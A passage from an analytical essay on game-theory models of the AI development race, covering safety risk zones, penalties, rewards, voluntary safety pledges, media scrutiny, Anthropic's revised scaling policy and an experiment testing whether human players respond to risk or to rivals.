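| 2 | 50% | 83% |
| 3 | 67% | 89% |

These percentages are far higher than the nuclear industry's one-in-a-million figures, but they measure a different kind of risk. Here *p* is a developer's risk of losing its own earnings, which can happen without anyone dying.

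The order of the zones seems to hold under some changes to the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version for experiments, with the same *s*, *b* and *c* but a prize of only 100 and an average length of nine rounds. In this version, only a winner can suffer a setback. The three treatments set the highest possible risk at 10%, 60% and 90%, which puts one in each zone. In an evolutionary model of this version, the most common strategy is to always work unsafely at 10%, to start unsafely and then copy the rival at 60%, and to start safely and then copy the rival at 90%. These are predictions about simulated developers, and people who play the game may behave differently.

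With more than two developers, the lower boundary stays where it is but the upper one rises. For *N* developers it becomes

*p* > 1 − 1/(*N* × *H*<sub>*N*</sub> × *s*), where *H*<sub>*N*</sub> = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*

With five developers and *s* at 1.5, copying selects safety only when the risk is above 94%, so the dilemma zone runs from 33% to 94%. A larger group is more likely to contain an unsafe developer, and one is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones.

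Inspections have little effect in a short race because a developer that gets caught loses only one round's income, which is trivial compared with the prize. Han and colleagues get the same two boundaries even if the developer keeps losing income for many more rounds. To make a difference, a penalty would have to slow the developer or reduce its chance of winning the prize.

### Two doubts about the outer zones

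The case for leaving the innovation zone alone depends on the model counting earnings per round. Two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones but get it in fewer rounds. Dividing the prize by the number of rounds makes sense if the winners can go on to another race, or if finishing early is valuable in itself. It makes less sense if the prize can be won only once and would be worth as much a year later. If total earnings matter instead, the *s* drops out of the table, and two unsafe developers earn 1 − *p* each, against 1 each for safe developers. Safety is then better for the group at any level of risk, but copying still selects unsafe work up to a risk of 67%, so the innovation zone disappears and the dilemma zone covers that whole range.

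In AI, a better translation tool is one product in a long series, and a firm that gets it sooner can start on the next one sooner. But the race to build a system that gives its owner a permanent lead over everyone else might be the last of its kind. In that case, only the value of having the system earlier could justify the extra risk.

The compliance zone is also less reassuring than its name suggests, because developers can get stuck working unsafely. A safe developer facing an unsafe one earns nothing, so once everyone works unsafely, nobody gains by being the first to stop. Unsafe work by everyone is therefore a Nash equilibrium at every risk below 100%. The upper boundary only shows which state a population of imitators will mostly occupy over a very long time, after many random trials. A few large firms that all started out working unsafely could stay that way for years, even at a risk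 of 90%. Han and colleagues accept that encouragement can be useful in this zone while developers are still exploring, but the case for a rule is stronger than that if an industry starts out unsafe.

### Why a long race differs

If the prize is very far away, developers care more about their income each round than about the prize. For a prize of 10,000, Han and colleagues find that this shift happens when the prize is around 10,000 rounds away, which makes it worth only 1 per round, compared with 4 from the market.

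Suppose first that nobody monitors developers. Two safe developers each earn *b*/2 − *c*, which is 1 with the numbers above. Two unsafe developers each earn (1 − *p*) × *b*/2, or 2(1 − *p*). Unsafe work earns the group more as long as *p* is below 2*c*/*b*, or 50%. But the conditional strategy beats constant unsafe work once *p* exceeds *c*/*b*, or 25%. When *p* is between 25% and 50%, developers are therefore too careful to maximise their joint earnings. This reverses the dilemma, and Han and colleagues conclude that governments should promote risk-taking in that range.

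This advice needs more caution than the advice for short races. Speed has no effect on the first boundary in a long race, because the market is worth *b* per round however fast the developers work. The whole gain from unsafe work comes from saving the cost of safety, which is half of a safe developer's income in the example. If safety cost 0.1 instead of 1, unsafe work would be better for the group only if the risk were below 5%.

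The 25% figure depends on a payoff that doesn't fit the rule that the risk of a setback rises with the share of unsafe rounds. A conditional developer facing an unsafe one works unsafely in every round after the first, but the preprint's payoff table gives it no risk of a setback. If it had the same risk as its rival, its boundary would also be 50%, and this particular case for promoting risk would disappear.

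A different version of the argument is stronger. Suppose unsafe work has a 50% chance of being caught in each round. A safe developer gets the whole market whenever its rival is caught, so copying favours always working safely over always working unsafely, whatever the risk. Two unsafe developers would still earn more than two safe ones if the risk, *p*, were below 33%. At a risk of 10%, they would earn 1.35 each instead of 1, and with no monitoring they would earn 1.8. Less monitoring would therefore raise developers' earnings at that risk. But when the risk is high, Han and colleagues find that earnings are highest with moderate monitoring.

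In all of these cases they measure social welfare by developers' average earnings, so a customer who avoids a dangerous product after an inspection counts only as a lost sale. A model that leaves out the harm to people that monitoring prevents will tend to overstate how often monitoring is excessive.

A regulator would also have to know whether a race is short or long. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, thought that AI able to do anything humans can do would probably take very long to develop, while self-driving cars would soon be safer than the average driver. Someone who expects human-level AI within a few years would treat it as a short race and might give the opposite advice.

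### What a mistake about the zone costs

Even with the right time-scale, a regulator needs to know *p* and *s*, and Han says the data to estimate them are usually missing early on. He suggests punishing only developers who break a safety agreement they chose to join. A regulator considering a rule for everyone can at least ask which mistake would be worse.

The next table illustrates the short-race formulas with figures calculated for this text. It assumes that unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, and that the regulator can't tell whether the risk of a setback is 20% or 60%. Values are scaled so that development is worth 1 when all developers work safely.

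| | Risk is 20% | Risk is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| No rule, so everyone works unsafely | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| A rule makes everyone work safely | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of the wrong decision | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Under-regulation loses twice as much value as over-regulation here. If *q* is the chance of the low-risk case, where the risk is 20%, going without a rule is worth 1.2*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) on average. That exceeds 1, the value of requiring safety, only if *q* is above two thirds. The regulator should therefore require safety when *q* is below two thirds, which means that at even odds it should not wait for proof of danger.

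The average risk gives the same answer. When *q* is two thirds, the average of the two risks is 33%, which is the edge of the innovation zone. Earnings fall in a straight line as *p* rises, so a regulator who had to make one permanent decision would need only a best estimate of *p*, not the spread around it.

The spread of possible risks matters if the regulator can learn the true risk before choosing a rule. At even odds, requiring safety straight away is worth 1. Learning the true risk first is worth 1.2 half of the time and 1 the other half, or 1.1 on average. Finding out is therefore worth up to a tenth of the value of safe development, provided the answer comes before the race is over. This is another argument for the limited trial releases that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend.

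The cut-off of two thirds is for a rule that works perfectly and costs nothing to enforce. If enforcement used up 0.1, the rule would be worth 0.9, and the regulator should impose it only when the chance of the low-risk case was below one half. A rule that developers could evade would be worth even less.

### Setbacks that spread to rivals

The basic model's most serious weakness is that a setback harms only the developer that took the risk. An unsafe AI system could also harm competitors, customers and people who have never used it. Han and colleagues therefore test a version in which a safe developer loses a fraction γ of its earnings when its unsafe rival has a setback. When γ is 0, only the unsafe developer loses, and when γ is 1, the safe developer also loses all its earnings.

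In a short race, both boundaries stay where they were, at 33% and 78% when *s* is 1.5. This is because a safe developer with an unsafe rival has already lost the prize, so the disaster can take away only the small income the developer earned during the race.

In a long race, the safe developer has more to lose, and a shared disaster makes safe work less attractive. Without monitoring, the boundary for the conditional strategy rises from 25% when γ is 0 to 33% when it is 0.5 and 50% when it is 1. Han and colleagues regard this as an improvement because developers, who had been too cautious for their joint benefit, now take more risk. They are correct by their measure of welfare, but this is an odd reason to welcome a disaster spreading to developers who had been careful.

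This version also barely accounts for the danger that two unsafe developers pose to each other. Each still survives with probability 1 − *p*, which is right if one common disaster strikes both. If each could cause a separate disaster that ruined both, they would survive only with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>. In a short race with *s* at 1.5, safety would then be better for the group when the risk exceeds 18%, rather than 33%.

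Models built around a catastrophe that affects everyone reach different conclusions about high risks. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, describes a "suicide region" in which firms deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it. This region grows as the catastrophic risk rises. Firms gain little by waiting, because a firm that holds back can lose the prize to a rival and still suffer the catastrophe the rival causes. The region disappears if the competitors share enough of the prize. If this model describes advanced AI better, a regulator can't rely on extreme danger to make developers careful, as it does in the compliance zone.

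Shared danger can also encourage restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes an equilibrium in which a firm that is behind always races, while the leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety research and waits for either the research or its rival to catch up. When two firms are level, both pause unless their systems are too far ahead of safety research, in which case both race. The risk developers have already taken on may therefore matter as much as the size of the catastrophe.

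### Harm to people outside the race

None of the versions that Han and colleagues test includes people who aren't competing. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) offer one defence of this choice in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, where they argue that many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may fall first and most directly on its developers and their immediate users. They contrast AI with nuclear weapons, whose owners are less exposed to accidents with their own arsenals. But users are not developers, and harm that begins with either group can spread to other people. If a company's system helped someone release a pathogen, the company might lose its business, but people who had never used the system could die.

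A small change to the short-race formula shows how much this omission matters. It is again an illustration made for this text and not a result of the original paper. Let *D* be the loss to outsiders from one developer's setback, in units of what a developer earns when everyone works safely. Fast development is then worth *s*(1 − *p*) − *pD* to society, compared with 1 for safe development. The two are equal when

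*p* = (*s* − 1) / (*s* + *D*)

Any higher risk is too much. With *s* at 1.5, the results are:

| Loss to outsiders (*D*) | Highest acceptable risk of a setback | Dilemma zone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% to 78% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% to 78% |
| 10 | 4% | 4% to 78% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.5% to 78% |

The upper end of the dilemma zone doesn't change, because developers who don't bear the harm have no reason to react to it. The innovation zone shrinks from the top as *D* rises, until almost nothing remains. A race with a 20% risk, which seemed worthwhile at 1.2, is worth exactly 1 when *D* is 1. A regulator unsure whether the risk is 20% or 60% would therefore gain nothing by going without a rule. When *D* is 10, the same race is worth −0.8.

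Outsiders can also benefit from speed, and ignoring this would bias the answer towards strict rules. Suppose users gain as much as developers do and, like developers, get their benefits 1.5 times as fast when developers hurry but lose them after a setback. Total benefits are then twice as large, so a loss of 10 counts as a loss of 5, and the highest acceptable risk rises from 4% to about 8%. For a medical system whose benefits go mostly to patients, the correction could be much bigger.

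Making developers pay for the harm would shrink the dilemma zone by lowering its upper limit. If each had to pay *D* after a setback, copying would lead developers to choose safety once *p* exceeded (3*s* − 1)/(3*s* + 2*D*). When *s* is 1.5 and *D* is 10, this threshold is 14%, compared with 78% without liability. Developers would still hurry at risks between 4% and 14%, because each would want to reach the prize first. The 14% figure assumes that a firm could pay ten times what it would have earned by working safely.

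## Penalties for everyone compared with binding voluntary commitments

In a short race, a penalty changes what developers do only if it slows them down. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, added such penalties to their race model, along with rewards for safe work. They found that penalties can reduce risk-taking in the dilemma zone, but can also suppress it in the innovation zone, where risk-taking is beneficial in the model. Because of this, some of the same researchers turned to a scheme that punishes only developers who break a safety pledge.

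### How a penalty slows both sides

The developers in the model penalise each other. A punisher always works safely. If its rival works unsafely in one round, the punisher slows the rival down from the next round onwards. It might do this by reporting the rival to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to share research. Punishing takes effort, so the punisher loses some speed too.

How much it loses can determine who wins the race. In the next table, unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the race takes 100 rounds at normal speed, and both penalties reduce the offender's speed by 1.

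| | Cheap penalty | Costly penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Speed the punisher loses | 0.3 | 1 |
| Punisher's speed afterwards | 0.7 | 0 |
| Offender's speed afterwards | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Who finishes first | The punisher, after about 142 rounds | The offender, after 198 rounds |

Under the cheap penalty, the offender loses the prize. Under the costly penalty, it still wins but needs 198 rounds instead of 67, so it earns about a third as much per round.

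Even a costly penalty can therefore discourage unsafe work. Suppose that the punisher and the offender each lose the same amount of speed, *a*. The offender then needs *r* = (*W* − *a*)/(*s* − *a*) rounds to finish, and copying favours punishers over unsafe developers when

*p* > 1 − 1/(*s* + 2*W*/*r*)

| Speed each side loses (*a*) | Copying favours punishers above a risk of |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78% |
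| 0.5 | 72% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 1.4 | 41% |
| 1.5 or more | 33% |

In the last row, neither side makes any progress, so an unsafe developer earns nothing against a punisher. The boundary falls to 33%, the bottom of the dilemma zone, so the penalty works throughout the zone. Han and colleagues contrast this with simpler cooperation games, in which punishment usually helps only if it harms the punisher much less than the offender.

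Unsafe work can still come back. When everyone works safely, punishers have nobody to punish and earn the same as other safe developers. Safe developers who never punish can gradually replace them, and unsafe developers can then take over.

The costly penalty also works only by delaying the prize, which doesn't matter to a developer that cares only about total earnings. And few companies could cut a competitor's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 by complaining. A regulator that could suspend a licence might, but then a government would be deciding on the penalty instead of a rival.

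### How penalties suppress useful risks

The same penalties apply in the innovation zone. At a risk of 10%, two unsafe developers earn 1.35 each, compared with 1 each for two safe ones. With the penalty that does little harm to the punisher, however, a punisher beats an unsafe rival to the prize. Copying then favours punishers over unsafe developers at any level of risk, even zero, and if punishers take over, everyone earns 1 instead of 1.35. In Han and colleagues' simulations, penalties reduce unsafe work in the innovation zone when they harm the punisher little and the offender a lot. The penalties that work best in the dilemma zone are therefore also the most likely to cause over-regulation if the risk turns out to be low.

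This result is theoretical and covers only losses in developers' earnings. If setbacks also harmed outsiders enough, a penalty that stopped fast development would serve its purpose.

### What rewards do differently

A rewarding developer works safely and helps safe rivals to go faster, for example by sharing knowledge or staff, at some cost to its own speed. If it gives up a speed of *a* to add *g* to its rival's, copying favours rewarders over unsafe developers when

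*p* > 1 − (1 + *g* − *a*)/(3*s*)

In one example, Han and colleagues set *a* to 1.5 and *g* to 3. Two rewarders then each work at a speed of 2.5, compared with 1.5 for unsafe work, and the boundary drops from 78% to 44%. Rewards help only if *g* is larger than *a*, but a penalty can help even when it slows both sides equally.

Rewarders never become common, because a safe developer can accept help and give none. Rewarders can displace unsafe developers, but safe developers who give no rewards soon replace them. In the dilemma zone, rewards still reduce unsafe work, though usually by less than penalties do. In the innovation zone, rewards do no damage, because unsafe developers overtake the safe ones who give no rewards. If developers can use both rewards and penalties, punishers displace rewarders too, and the outcome is much the same as with penalties alone.

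Han and colleagues therefore suggest rewards when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, and penalties when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products. The only rewards they model are those that competitors give each other. A government grant would avoid the free-riding, but taxpayers would have to fund it and someone would have to check that the recipients worked safely.

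### Punishing only broken pledges

To use penalties only where they help, a regulator would need to know the risk and the speed of unsafe work. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) looks for a way to regulate without that knowledge. Before a race begins, each of two developers can pledge to work safely, and the pledge takes effect only if both make it. A developer that then works unsafely faces a penalty, but one that never pledged does not.

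The comparison uses the settings of the short race, with a prize of 10,000 and 100 developers, who follow five strategies. The strategy names below are plain-English substitutes for the paper's abbreviations.

| Strategy | Offers to pledge | If both pledge | If there is no agreement | Where it prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open risk-taker | No | – | Works unsafely | Innovation zone |
| Punishing pledger | Yes | Works safely and punishes cheats | Works unsafely | Lower part of the dilemma zone |
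| Safe non-pledger | No | – | Works safely | Upper part of the dilemma zone and the compliance zone |
| Non-punishing pledger | Yes | Works safely | Works unsafely | Nowhere |
| False pledger | Yes | Works unsafely | Works unsafely | Nowhere, but can survive if punishment is costly |

Developers therefore mostly take risks when the risk is low and work safely when it is high, which is the best result by the model's measure in all three zones.

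In the short race, when a punishing pledger meets an open risk-taker, they have no agreement, so both work unsafely and each earns *s*(1 − *p*). Two open risk-takers earn the same. Two pledgers earn 1 each, minus any small cost of making the pledge. Pledging is therefore better for a developer when 1 is greater than *s*(1 − *p*), which is also the condition for safe work to be better for developers as a group. When *s* is 1.5, this holds if the risk is above 33%.

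When the risk exceeds 67%, a lone unsafe developer earns less than the safe developers around it. Safe development can then persist without any agreement, so pledges add little.

### Cheap and costly enforcement

Han and colleagues test the same two penalties as in the first table above. The penalty that burdens the punisher less makes a false pledger lose the race, so cheating brings no advantage, and there is less unsafe work in the dilemma zone than under the more burdensome penalty. The more burdensome penalty brings the punisher to a standstill while the cheat goes on to win, so some false pledgers survive. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a cheat's public reputation could be a more effective punishment.

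The paper compares these results with a compulsory system, in which every developer has in effect agreed to work safely and faces a penalty if it doesn't. With the cheap penalty, this system prevents much of the unsafe work in the innovation zone, where such work is beneficial in the model, and with the costly penalty it leaves a lot of unsafe work in the dilemma zone. Voluntary pledges do better in both cases. A developer who refuses to pledge is easy to identify, and the pledgers respond by working unsafely too, so the refuser gains no advantage and nobody has to impose a penalty.

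An outside institution could punish offenders instead, so no developer would lose speed by enforcing the agreement. The results are similar. When the institution reduces an offender's speed by 1, pledges reduce unsafe work in the dilemma zone without affecting the other two zones, while the same penalty applied to everyone causes over-regulation in the innovation zone. A smaller penalty of 0.5 causes less over-regulation but works less well in the dilemma zone, because it lowers an unsafe developer's speed only from 1.5 to 1, the same as a safe developer's.

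The institution needs to know who has pledged and who has cheated, but not how risky the technology is. Developers don't need to know the risk either, because they copy whichever strategy earns more. But setbacks affect earnings only after they occur, so in practice developers would learn the risk by suffering some of them. That might be tolerable for a faulty translation tool, but it would not work for a catastrophe that nobody survives.

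### What the scheme depends on

Pledging is attractive only because pledgers stop working safely when a rival refuses to pledge. If they worked safely regardless, a developer that openly took risks would win the whole prize without any penalty, and the boundary would return to 78%. Han and colleagues report similar results for a variant in which some developers work safely without an agreement, but the pledgers who punish in that variant still retaliate against refusers. The scheme therefore depends on a threat to behave dangerously, which would also endanger bystanders if carried out.

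The model has only two developers in each race. With five, one developer's refusal could release the other four from their promises, or leave them bound while the developer that refused won the race. Han and colleagues expect the same broad conclusions for larger groups, but leave agreements among more than two developers to future work.

Developers must also be able to catch cheats quickly. In the model, a pledger sees what its partner did in the previous round, but AI companies do much of their work in private. Suppose a false pledger hides its unsafe work for *k* rounds, building a lead of 0.5*k*, and then faces the penalty that slows it to a speed of 0.5 and the punisher to 0.7. It still wins the race if it can hide for 37 rounds, just over half the 67 it would need to finish without a penalty.

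The most serious gap is that the scheme doesn't account for harm to people outside the race. Since developers compare only their own earnings, open risk-takers prevail up to a risk of 33%, however much outsiders are harmed. In the earlier example, harm to outsiders lowered the highest acceptable risk to 4%, so the scheme would allow too much risk anywhere between 4% and 33%. It would not protect outsiders harmed by a developer who never pledged. Ordinary liability law might compensate some victims, but the model doesn't include it.

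A regulator could close part of this gap by requiring a minimum level of safety from everyone and using pledges for precautions above that level. The regulator would then need at least a rough estimate of the harm to outsiders, the kind of knowledge the scheme was meant to make unnecessary.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Few real pledges have the penalty that the model relies on. Most are what lawyers call soft law, such as codes of conduct and professional guidelines, which governments can't directly enforce. Han and colleagues stress that their scheme is different because developers who sign accept that they can be punished. They suggest legal contracts as one way to enforce it, and they think the enforcing body would probably have to be international because AI developers compete worldwide.

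Anthropic's best-known pledge shows what can happen without such a body. The company published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it was the first framework of its kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. The policy set capability thresholds and the safety measures each would require. Anthropic pledged to pause if it could not put those measures in place in time.

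Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped that promise. It separates what the company will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections but moved measures such as stronger security against theft by states to the list of recommendations. It also introduced a public list of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and risk reports every three to six months.

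The main reason it gives is competition. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful firms "would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The announcement by Anthropic (2026) adds several practical reasons:

- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.
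- Governments had acted slowly, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- A single company might be unable to implement the strictest measures. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes its highest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

In the race model, a developer in the dilemma zone who stays safe against an unsafe rival loses the prize, so Anthropic's old promise would have been hard to keep, because the company made it alone and required nothing of its competitors. The promise did allow exceptions. Williams and Freund explain that the first version let Anthropic relax its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, while the second also let it do so if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, writes in *Responsible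 Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, though it was easy to get the impression that the company had bound itself.

The new policy is closer to the conditional pledges in the model. For its most capable systems, Anthropic still promises to delay if it clearly leads its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that all those at the same level can show they have contained catastrophic risk. It makes no promise to delay if a careless rival is close behind. A pledger in the model would also stop being careful in that situation, but that pledger has a partner who signed the same agreement and a way to punish cheating. Anthropic has neither, and can rewrite its policy at any time.

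Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a report in which the company admits a high risk but justifies the release will attract less attention. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without becoming more open. On balance, however, they prefer an honest policy to a promise to pause that they doubt Anthropic would ever have kept. They add that the old thresholds gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached one.

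Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, but argues that the company broke promises others had relied on and so made future agreements between companies and governments harder. The commitment model supports his concern, because a pledge affects a rival's behaviour only if the rival expects the pledger to keep it. A broken promise can therefore also weaken later promises by companies that have kept theirs.

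Non-binding goals can still produce results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated system to search for ways around its biological-weapons safeguards, meeting one of its goals almost three months early. But Anthropic itself chose the goal, designed the comparison and judged the result.

Anthropic has also slowed down without a binding promise. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it had delayed the training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. This is weak evidence that investors reward caution, since the company had been listed for less than a month and rumours of a technical breakthrough were circulating. But the delay does show that a leading developer may slow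 down voluntarily, at least for a few weeks.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a careful company can lead others to improve because recruits, customers and the press favour good practices. He also calls for legislation that would bind the whole industry. One of his proposals is a waiting period before developers use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Nolan reports that Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic will try 14 days on its own. The company is therefore volunteering for less than a quarter of the delay it would accept if its rivals had to wait as well.

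### Reputation as a penalty

Without legal enforcement, the main penalty for breaking a pledge is damage to a company's reputation. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models how far that penalty could keep developers acting safely. Press coverage has sometimes changed what companies do. For example, the paper mentions that after the news site Vox investigated contracts that stopped departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company, OpenAI removed the clauses.

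In their model, developers choose to make a safe or an unsafe product. Users can always adopt it, never adopt it, or follow one of two kinds of media. Reliable media cost the user something and identify a developer correctly with probability *q*. Unreliable media are free, but their advice is no better than a coin toss.

A developer earns *b* whenever a user adopts its product, and safety costs it *c*. If all users follow reliable media, a safe developer earns *qb* − *c* on average and an unsafe one earns (1 − *q*)*b*. Safety therefore pays when

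(2*q* − 1) × *b* > *c*

With *b* at 0.4 and media that are right 90% of the time (*q*), developers would accept a safety cost of up to 0.32. With media that are right only 60% of the time, the limit would be 0.08. In the simulations, where some users don't follow reliable media, safe development breaks down when safety costs more than about 0.25 or when reliable information costs users more than about 0.35.

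Safe development tends not to last in this model. When most products are safe, users stop paying for reliable information and adopt every product. Unsafe developers then exploit them until the information is worth paying for again. If users gain 0.4 from a safe product, lose 0.8 from an unsafe one and pay 0.1 for information, paying is worthwhile only while fewer than about 82% of products are safe. The press can therefore limit unsafe development but can't eliminate it permanently.

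The outcome also depends on the strategies that developers and users start with. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting combinations, and 38.6% of them ended with every developer unsafe and no user willing to adopt anything. Smaller simulated populations, in which people sometimes try a new strategy at random, could recover from that state.

Media scrutiny shares the main weakness of voluntary pledges. In this model, an unsafe product harms only its user, who can avoid the harm by not adopting it. But a customer who profits from a system that endangers other people has much less reason to stop using it after a bad report.

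## Whether developers respond to risk or to rivals

The models described so far predict developers' behaviour from what they would earn. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested the race model, which Han had helped to build, by having pairs of strangers play a version of it for money. The researchers wanted to know whether players' choices would depend mainly on the risk of a setback, their own taste for risk, or what the other player did.

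### A race for a two-pound prize

In each round, both players choose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moves a player forward by one step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. From the fifth round onwards, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasts nine rounds on average.

Players earn units worth 2p each. If both choose safely in a round, they get 1 unit each, and if both choose unsafely, they get 2 each. If they choose differently, the unsafe player gets 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Choosing unsafely therefore pays 1.4 units more in every round, whatever the rival does. At the end, the player who has gone further wins 100 units, or both get 50 if they tie.

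Unsafe work also builds up a private risk of a setback, which wipes out everything the player earned in the race. The risk is the share of rounds in which the player chose unsafe work, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 90%, a player who chose unsafe work in six of nine rounds has a 60% risk. Only players who win or tie can suffer a setback.

The next table uses the paper's formulas to give the average earnings, in units, of a player who never changes course.

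| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always unsafe, against a safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always safe, against an unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Two players who always hurry do slightly better than two safe players in the 10% version, but far worse in the 60% and 90% versions. A player who responded only to these payoffs would have good reason to care which version they were in.

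Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn a bonus of up to £5. In all, 340 people finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The people whose choices the researchers analysed were 28 on average, and 44% were South African. During the race, each player's screen showed both players' previous moves, earnings, risk and progress.

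### What the planned tests found

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their predictions before collecting any data. Researchers who search finished data for patterns will find some by chance, so a result predicted beforehand is better evidence.

From the second round onwards, players chose unsafe work 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% of the time when it was 90%. This went against the main prediction, which was that players would choose safety more often at the higher maximum risk.

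The higher risk may still have had some effect. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the data are consistent with a true difference of up to about six percentage points in either direction, and the margin would be wider after allowing for the influence that paired players have on each other. But the data rule out anything like the shift from reckless to careful that the race model predicts between its middle and upper zones.

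The other planned test concerned attitudes to risk. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. Players who picked riskier gambles did not choose unsafe work significantly more often, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the races with a maximum risk of 10% after the first results, when their revised model predicted a clearer difference at low risk. Players in these races chose unsafe work 64% of the time. In a direct comparison, the gap of about eight points between this group and each of the others is only just statistically significant. A figure caption in the preprint reverses the direction of this difference.

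This evidence is weaker than it looks. The three groups played at different times, between June 2024 and July 2025, and their mix of nationalities differed. South Africans made up 69% of players in the 10% races, 23% in the 60% races and 43% in the 90% races. The direct comparison also treats the two players in a pair as independent. In regressions that adjust for nationality and account for the pairing, the differences between the three risk levels are no longer significant.

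### What players did respond to

Fernández Domingos and Han found little in the planned tests, so they looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices that 338 players made after the first round. These exploratory analyses suggest explanations for later experiments to test.

The best predictor of a player's next choice was the rival's previous one. In the fullest regression, when a player had just chosen safely, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing unsafe work to about 65%. When the player had just chosen unsafely, the rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds by about 2.7.

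The size of this effect depends on the method. The regression that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance gives each pair its own baseline, because some pairs hurry more than others throughout. With those baselines, a rival's unsafe move multiplies the odds by only about 1.3, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. This lower figure may understate the effect, since one reason a pair hurries throughout is that each player has been copying the other. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading any of these figures as the causal effect of one move on the next, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

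The evidence is much weaker for the idea behind the paper's title, that falling behind makes players reckless. In the fullest regression, each step of lead lowers the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but only when both players have just chosen safely. This result is barely significant, and it loses significance if the regression omits the player's first-round choice. When a player has just chosen unsafely and the rival safely, the same estimates imply that a bigger lead goes with more unsafe work. In a simpler regression with one overall effect of position, that effect is not clearly different from zero.

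Even a reliable effect of this kind would be hard to interpret, because only winners can suffer a setback under the rules. A player who expects to lose the race can choose unsafe work without expecting a setback, and earns 1.4 units more each round by doing so. Trailing players might therefore choose unsafe work for the extra earnings rather than from fear of falling behind. A real company that is losing a race still faces the risk of a setback, since its systems can fail whether or not it comes first.

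Players who began with an unsafe choice were also somewhat more likely to choose unsafely later. Together, these factors explain only a small part of the variation in players' choices from one round to the next.

### A model fitted to the results

To understand the patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies. One always works safely and another always unsafely. The other two copy the rival's previous move, one starting safely and the other unsafely. As in the original race model, members of a population copy the strategies of those who earn more, and sometimes try one at random.

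When copying depends strongly on earnings, the model gives the pattern already described for simulated developers. Unsafe work dominates at 10%, remains very common at 60%, and almost disappears at 90%, where most players start safely and then copy their rival.

The last result occurs because, at 90%, a player who faces an unsafe rival does best by choosing safely once and then hurrying. The player then stays half a step behind for the rest of the race, with no prize but no risk. This earns about 17 units on average, compared with 7 for matching the rival from the start.

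This version of the model therefore predicts a very large difference between 60% and 90%, where the players showed none. To fit the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make the simulated players much less sensitive to earnings. At the best-fitting value, a simulated player who sees another earn 50 units more copies that player 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The fitted model matches the general pattern in the data, with more unsafe work at 10% and little difference between the higher levels.

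That is a modest achievement. If the four strategies were equally common, players would choose unsafe work about half the time whatever the risk, so a model based mostly on chance already comes close to the observed 56% to 64%. Fernández Domingos and Han also chose the strategies after seeing the data. The model plausibly explains how copying could sustain unsafe work, but this explanation needs to be tested in a new experiment.

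### What this means for setting a penalty

In the race models, developers switch from unsafe to safe work when the expected cost crosses a boundary. In an earlier example, making them pay for harm to outsiders lowered that boundary from 78% to 14%. A regulator who trusted such a calculation could set the penalty just high enough to change behaviour.

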